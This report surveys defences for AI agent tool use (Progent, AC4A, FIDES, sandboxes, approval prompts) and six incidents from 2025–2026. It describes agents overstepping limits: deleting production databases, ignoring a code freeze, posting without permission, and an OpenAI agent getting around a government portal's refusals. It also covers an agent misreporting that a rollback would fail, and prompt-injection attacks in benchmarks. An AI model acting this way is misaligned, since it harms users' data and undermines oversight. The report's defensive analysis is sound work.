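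The check covers only the contents of the call. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They suggest "effect contracts", which describe what a tool may read, send and change. Software could compare these contracts with the policy, and developers would have to keep them up to date.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. A log might show that the assistant read the stranger's email just before proposing to forward her correspondence. That would help an investigator find the cause, but the email gave the assistant no authority to send anything.

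### Hiding tools from the model

A developer could tell the model which tools it may use instead of checking its calls in software. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this approach with 200 tasks designed to get a model to choose a forbidden tool. Each task presented between 71 and 182 tools, some from an area where the agent had no permission. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a $5,000 refund.

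Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received no guidance. In the second, it received a list of permitted tools and an instruction to use no others. In the third, a proxy between the model and the tools removed the forbidden ones, so the model received only the permitted tools. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Explicit list | Forbidden tools hidden |
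|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract says the 48–68% range comes from models that were instructed not to use the tools, but the results show that it comes from the tests without guidance. Instructions helped a great deal with two of the models but only slightly with Qwen. Claims of special authority were the most effective lure for Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the list.

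These rates may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the test forced the model to choose a tool every time. In a separate test, Uppala let models decline 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With the explicit list, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These figures can't be used to correct the table, because the requests were different and some of the calls may have used permitted tools, but they suggest that Haiku would often have declined in the first test if it had been allowed to.

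The zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot select a tool that is missing from its list. If it invents the name of a hidden tool, or copies one from an injected instruction, the proxy checks again when the call arrives and rejects it. On ordinary permitted requests, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% with the explicit list to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy itself refused no authorised call. Uppala, the paper's only author, tested his own proxy, so an independent test of its side effects would be useful.

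Hiding a tool does not prevent misuse of the tools that remain. The stranger's message relied on `send_email`, which the model also needed to reply to the hospital. If the employee had wanted only a draft, removing `send_email` would have been the simplest protection. Because she wants the reply sent, the software has to check the arguments in each `send_email` call.

### Rules over tools and rules over resources

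Zhou and Zhang sort research on agent access control into four families. Policy specification turns a task or a user's preferences into rules. Identity and delegation establish who is acting and with whose permission. Action and resource enforcement checks operations as the agent attempts them. Information-flow control tracks data after the agent has read it. Zhou and Zhang place Progent and AC4A in the enforcement family, although Progent also generates rules from the user's task.

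Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against rules that allow or forbid calls according to the tool's name and arguments, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. Writing these rules by hand for every request would be tedious, so a language model drafts them and revises them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the next version adds those tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, another revision limits messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but no rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

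An injected instruction could also fool the model that drafts the rules. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that settles certain logical questions exactly. If P is the set of calls the old policy allows and P′ the set the new one allows, the revision takes effect automatically when

P′ ⊆ P

An expansion needs approval from a person or a standing setting. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of revisions were expansions.

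Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, and Progent cut that share to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes, or agents that work by clicking on a screen.

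AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, arrange resources in a hierarchy, much like folders on a computer. A calendar permission might be

`Year(2026)::Month(June), read`

and it covers every day in June, because permission for a parent includes its children. When the agent calls a calendar function, code supplied by the application works out which permissions that call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and runs the call only if nothing is left over. With the permission above, the agent can look for a free morning in June. It cannot look at July, and it cannot add an event on 29 June, because creating is a separate action from reading.

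The same permission applies when the agent uses a browser. AC4A hides the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it, including buttons for actions the user has not allowed. One AC4A permission for the employee's mailbox could therefore apply to both `send_email` and the "Send" button on the mail service's website, while a Progent rule applies only to the tool.

Somebody first has to connect the button to the permission in AC4A's configuration. Parts of a web page that match no entry in the configuration stay visible, so an omission or a redesigned page can expose information that the user meant to protect. Sharma and Grossman consider the need to maintain these entries AC4A's most significant practical limitation. Permissions also last until the user removes them. If the employee lets the agent move one meeting on Thursday, the agent could later delete another meeting on the same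 day.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A through demonstrations. They protected the records of a noughts-and-crosses game, then ran a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet, and showed the system blocking and allowing the calls it should. They did not measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it disrupts, so its results can't be compared with Progent's.

### Labels that follow the data

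A rule can approve the hospital's address without checking where the message's contents came from, so the reply might include a paragraph about a confidential work project that the assistant found in the same mailbox. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the software processes it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). It uses two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains how the labels combine when data is derived from two sources. The result is untrusted if either source was untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it.

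Suppose the hospital's letter has the readers {employee, hospital} and her work calendar has the readers {employee, manager}. A message that draws on both has the readers

{employee, hospital} ∩ {employee, manager} = {employee}

The software refuses to send it to anyone outside that set. If the memory had carried a label, this rule would have stopped the email that told her manager about her coeliac disease. But the rule also stops her reply to the hospital, because the offer of Thursday morning depends on her calendar. To send that reply, she would have to permit the release of her free times, an exception known as declassification.

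The trust label protects the decision to act. FIDES can require that no untrusted text was in the model's context when it proposed a consequential call. Applied to an ordinary agent, this would prevent the assistant from sending anything after it had read a single email from outside. FIDES gets around the problem by keeping such text away from the model that makes the plan:

1. The software stores the untrusted text of an email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
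2. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no tools does so, and its answer goes into another variable.
3. The planning model proposes a message to a recipient it took from the user's request, with the variable as the body.
4. The software inserts the text, checks the labels and runs the call if the policy permits.

A hostile email could still make the second model write a false or empty summary, but it could not change who receives the summary. Some plans depend on what an email contains, for example whether it asks for a meeting. In those cases, the planning model can see a yes-or-no answer, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang warn that even a one-word answer can do harm. If the question is whether somebody has approved a draft for release, a "yes" from the wrong source could lead the assistant to send confidential data outside the organisation.

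Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
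| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either agent. The policy therefore provides the security, and the variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks. The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is based on comparing the last two columns. FIDES completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

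Some of the failures were by design, because several banking tasks told the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent. A bank might accept an assistant that can't do this, but someone who wants an assistant to work through a to-do list from a colleague probably would not.

The perfect security score also depended on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know where an attack will appear, so it would have to label more data as untrusted and would probably block more useful work. Labels also track only the direct movement of data, so an outsider who can see which calls the agent makes may still learn something from them.

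Progent avoids most of this labelling and kept the agents more useful, but its rules can let through data that labels could stop. In Shi and colleagues' example, the rule allows a Slack message to the right person whatever the message contains.

### How reliable is human approval?

The sample policy requires the employee's approval before the assistant sends the reply. She needs to see the full address, the final text and any attachments, because a prompt that reads only "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives her no way to notice a wrong address. In a system like FIDES, the prompt should display the text that will fill the variable, since she can't tell from the variable's name what it contains.

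A complete permission prompt may still fail. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, cites research showing that people do not necessarily understand the permission requests they see, and that they pay less attention to warnings as the warnings repeat. It also cites usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. That may suit programming, where a developer can often undo a bad change, but a user who interrupts the assistant after it has sent the employee's medical letter cannot get the letter back.

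The habit forms easily because most requests are harmless. If one request in 500 is harmful, a person who always clicks "allow" makes the right choice 99.8% of the time. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests may deserve approval. The share of harmful requests that people approve is a more useful measure, but a company can calculate it only if it knows which requests were harmful. Even a good reviewer will approve some harmful requests, and the risk adds up over many requests, as it does with repeated injection attempts.

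The tests of Progent roughly compare careless and careful approval. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time when the system approved every expansion of the policy, and never when a person reviewed the initial policy and each later expansion. But that reviewer also removed unsuitable rules, which takes more thought than clicking to approve, and the automatic rules had already stopped most attacks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wrongly approves an expansion can undo some of the protection.

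Asking users to approve fewer tool calls should help them take each request seriously, provided that something reliable checks the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and automated review they cannot inspect. It also cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some attempts by agents to exceed their permissions when the user's request was ambiguous.

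AC4A lets users choose how to handle a refused call. The agent can ask for the missing permission or look for a way to do without it. A model can also work out which permission is missing and either wait for the user to approve it or grant it immediately. Sharma and Grossman call the last setting "YOLO" and say it is "not secure at all" apart from keeping a log.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. If the employee approves an exchange with the hospital about one appointment, the assistant could confirm the new time without asking again. The software would need to store the recipient and purpose with her approval, so that the approval would not also cover discussing her test results or writing to another department.

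### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only approved files and network addresses. The operating system or another program enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model proposes, even if the user is too tired to check it carefully.

Sandboxes are most useful when an agent writes and runs its own code. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to convert a scan of the hospital's letter into text, and it writes a short program to do so. The tool call is `run_code` followed by a long argument, and a check on the call can't easily determine everything the program might do. If the sandbox contains only one folder and has no network connection, the program can't read her other files or upload the letter.

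Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that confine agents below the level of the tool call. AgentBound restricts the programs that run MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts the web requests that a browser agent makes. A file name can point to a different file by the time the agent opens it, so ZTAC identifies the actual file before deciding whether to allow an operation, then checks that the operation reaches that same file.

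A sandbox helps much less with a service that the task requires. The assistant must connect to the mail service to send her reply, and it connects to the same place whether the message is for the hospital or for a stranger. The table compares an approval prompt with a sandbox that contains one folder and can reach only the mail service.

| What the assistant tries to do | Approval prompt | Sandbox |
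|---|---|---|
| Run a program that copies files from her whole disk | Works if she understands the code | Blocks it |
| Upload the letter to an unknown website | Works if she notices the address | Blocks it |
| Email the letter to a stranger | Works if she notices the recipient | Lets it through |
| Offer the hospital the wrong date | Works if she notices the date | Lets it through |

ceLLMate gives finer control over what an assistant can do on a website. It links web requests to actions such as making a purchase, so it can treat two requests to the same site differently, but someone has to write those links and keep them current. It is sensible to let the assistant work uninterrupted inside the sandbox and ask the user only about messages, payments and other actions that have effects outside it.

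## Documented failures of tool permissions

Public accounts of six incidents from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to show which control was missing or failed. In two, coding agents deleted live databases. In the other four, a Meta engineer followed an agent's advice and exposed data to colleagues, Microsoft's assistant read emails it should have skipped, thieves used a chatbot's access tokens, and an OpenAI agent opened files on a government server. Important details of several incidents come from only one of the parties.

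### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database its customers relied on, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

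By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised Railway also accepted the token for deleting volumes.

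Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports Crane's complaint that Railway neither asked for confirmation nor limited the token to one environment. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. It also removed the recent backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The token was the kind of leftover credential that NIST had warned about. It also worked in production, so keeping the agent in staging did not protect the production database.

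PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup that lacked recent reservations and customer sign-ups. The disruption lasted 30 hours. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that, according to both companies, Railway has since restored the data. Particle.news adds that Railway used off-site disaster backups, so a separate copy had survived, but PocketOS spent a weekend working without it. If PocketOS had kept its own daily copy in another account, it could have restored all but the last day's bookings.

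Railway confirmed the deletion, so it almost certainly happened, but the cause is less certain. Crane's post includes what he calls a written confession by the agent, and The Verge advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, so Railway's record of the request would be better evidence.

### Replit's code freeze

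In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, the app and its database were both on Replit. Lemkin had given the agent access to both by using it. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts.

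Tom's Hardware reports that the agent deleted the data even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and no software enforced it. The agent was also doing development work with permission to alter production data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this in a post that LatestLY reproduces, and wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

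The lasting harm was small because Lemkin recovered the data. According to Fortune, the agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. A user who asks an agent about damage it has caused should check the answer against the platform's own backup list.

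Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. NDTV reports that he also pointed to backups that users could restore with one click, and promised a refund and an investigation. Planning mode protects the data by withholding tools, as the proxy did in Uppala's tests. Separating the databases means that the agent's mistakes damage a copy instead of the original. Masad said this would prevent such deletions "categorically", but it would not if the agent found another credential for production, as PocketOS's agent did nine months later.

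### Meta's internal agent

A March 2026 incident at Meta depended on a person following an AI agent's advice. According to The Information, a technology news site, an employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice on the forum without being told to. The colleague followed the advice, which gave engineers access to systems they had no permission to see.

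Meta confirmed that faulty guidance from its AI agent led an engineer to expose sensitive company and user data to other employees (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*). The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave it the second-highest rating on its scale for security incidents. The Information reported that the agent had posted without permission, but this is less well established than the exposure itself.

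If that claim is right, Meta had let the agent post in an employee's workplace without checking whether anyone had approved the message. Showing the employee the draft first would have given her a chance to correct it, but she might have missed the error too. The agent also never opened the restricted data itself. The engineer made the change with their own permissions, as they might have on bad advice from a colleague.

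A second control was therefore missing when the engineer changed who could see the data. Software could have required another engineer to approve any change that exposed a large amount of user data. That protection would work whether the bad advice came from an agent or a person. Closing the exposure after two hours limited the harm, but employees had already read some of the data.

### Copilot and confidential emails

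Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search whatever its user can open. An employer can narrow that access by labelling emails "Confidential" and adding a data loss prevention rule meant to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, many employers had such a rule, but Copilot processed some of the labelled emails anyway.

Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Copilot's chat feature was summarising emails from users' Drafts and Sent Items folders even when they were labelled confidential. Microsoft blamed an error in its code. The software failed to enforce a permission that employers had set correctly. If an employee had replied to a hospital about her diagnosis and labelled the email confidential, Copilot could have read it in Sent Items and included the diagnosis in a summary.

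Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* says customers reported the bug on 21 January, and Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February. The bug may have started before anyone noticed it, so these dates don't show how long it lasted.

Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the affected folders were Drafts and Sent Items, which mostly hold messages users wrote themselves. It addresses only part of the concern, because an employer that excludes an email from Copilot may want to keep the text out of the assistant altogether, or to stop a user from pasting an unlabelled summary into another document.

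In *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, an administrator describes testing the rule by sending a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The rule worked, but Copilot still disclosed that an email about the project existed. An employer could repeat this test after every update, because a rule that looks correct in the settings may still fail in practice.

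### Salesloft Drift's stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Businesses that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept client records, and some had also connected it to email. Their administrators granted this access through OAuth, and Drift held the resulting access and refresh tokens.

In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that connected a chat agent to customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to take data directly from those accounts. The chat agent did not malfunction, and better training of its model would not have prevented the theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated, says the theft ran from at least 8 to 18 August and that the attackers exported large volumes of data. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

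The attackers had been able to use the tokens for days. Making access tokens expire after an hour would not have been enough, because the attackers had the refresh tokens too. Tying the tokens to a private key with DPoP would have protected them better. Salesforce could also have looked for unusual behaviour, such as a chat integration suddenly exporting a company's records in bulk.

Field Effect, a security company, reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, 12 days after the first known theft. Salesforce then disabled its other integrations with Salesloft. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift Email. According to Wiz, another security company, the attackers had used these tokens on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google revoked the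 affected tokens and disabled the connection.

An organisation that had disconnected only Salesforce on 20 August might have believed the incident was over while its email token still worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group advised customers to review every service connected to Drift, replace the credentials for each one and look for signs of unauthorised access. Customers could do this quickly only if they already had a list of those connections.

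### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent used an old Services Australia statistics portal to reach files that the agency had not made public. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and researchers used the portal to look up aggregate figures.

OpenAI had given the agent internet access and asked it to research public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying that this was part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Other laboratory evaluations in 2026 also led to breaches, including one in July in which OpenAI agents escaped from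 a sandbox into Hugging Face's systems. However, these cases mainly concern how companies isolate their test environments.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's refusals.

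Services Australia's server accepted instructions it should have rejected, and the agency did not notice. OpenAI had no control that stopped the agent when it went beyond looking up public figures. Nobody had given the agent an overly broad token. Limiting the agent to approved websites would have helped only if the list had left out the portal, which was an obvious place to research medical spending.

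The direct harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

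### The delay in telling Australia

The tabled documents show how long the news took to reach the government. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, and the day counts are calculated from them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
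| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

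OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay that followed to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it continued. The weakness in the portal was still open, and someone else could have found it. The choice of inbox then added about a day and a half to the delay, and the government took another week to inform its senior officials.

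OpenAI apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he testified that the breach should not have happened and the company's response had not been good enough. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity.

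Kwon credited this monitoring with letting OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. If so, the monitoring greatly shortened the delay but did not prevent the access. The case also casts doubt on an early reassurance from Marles, who said in September that agents' contact with three other sites, including the state's crime statistics bureau, appeared "entirely normal". The state's premier, Chris Minns, has said that an OpenAI agent got into a research database there.

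OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report one, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties under legislation planned for 2027.

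The recommendations are worded more cautiously than some of the headlines. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" and adds that the government did not release the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not create a duty or set a start date.

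Officials are also considering an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but adds that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. It is therefore unclear whether existing law covered the breach.

### Which controls would have helped

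The table compares the missing controls and estimates what four common safeguards would have done in each case.

| Case | Missing or failed control | Narrower scopes | Approval by a person | Separate backups | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token limited to managing domains | Prevented the deletion | Probably prevented it | Reduced the loss | Prevented it, if PocketOS had cancelled the token beforehand |
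| Replit | Separation of development from production | Prevented the deletion | Probably prevented it | Reduced the loss | Little help |
| Meta | Review of the advice and of the access change | Kept the advice off the forum | Helped if the reviewer spotted the error | No help | Shortened the exposure |
| Copilot | A working check on labels | No help, because the software ignored the existing limit | Little help | No help | Stopped further summaries once the employer disabled Copilot |
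| Salesloft Drift | Protection for long-lived tokens | Reduced the data exposed | No help, because the thieves bypassed the agent | No help | Shortened the theft |
| Medicare portal | A secure server and limits on the agent's actions | Helped only by blocking the portal | Possibly helped, if the agent had to ask after a refusal | No help | No token to revoke |

The two deletions are the strongest case for narrower scopes. Neither agent needed to be able to delete production data for its work, so removing that permission would have caused little disruption. Narrower scopes would help less with Drift, because a sales chatbot needs some customer records to do its job, and a token for those records would still be worth stealing.

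Approval depends more on the person giving it. At PocketOS, a person shown the prompt "Delete the production volume and its backups?" would probably have refused, since deletion was so far from the agent's task. At Meta, the engineer who followed the agent's advice was already a human check of sorts, and that check failed. A second reviewer would have needed to know which employees would gain access.

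Backups let both companies recover from the deletions, though they didn't prevent them. Backups can't make disclosed information private again. Revocation works best on credentials that nobody needs any more. Once an attacker is using a token, each day before revocation adds to the loss.

These six cases can't be used to estimate how often tool permissions fail, because nobody outside the providers knows the number of failures or the number of attempts. Incidents also become public for reasons unrelated to how common they are. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while a blocked deletion at another small company would probably never make the news. The table also can't be used to determine which safeguard works best in general, because it leaves out all the cases in which a safeguard worked.

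Mandatory reporting would improve the count of failures but not show the number of attempts, which companies could count from their own logs. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that after the Hugging Face breach the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That search covered many attempts, but only one kind of failure in one country, and Anthropic conducted it on its own systems. An outside auditor with access to the same records could check the result and count other failures, including deletions and unapproved messages.
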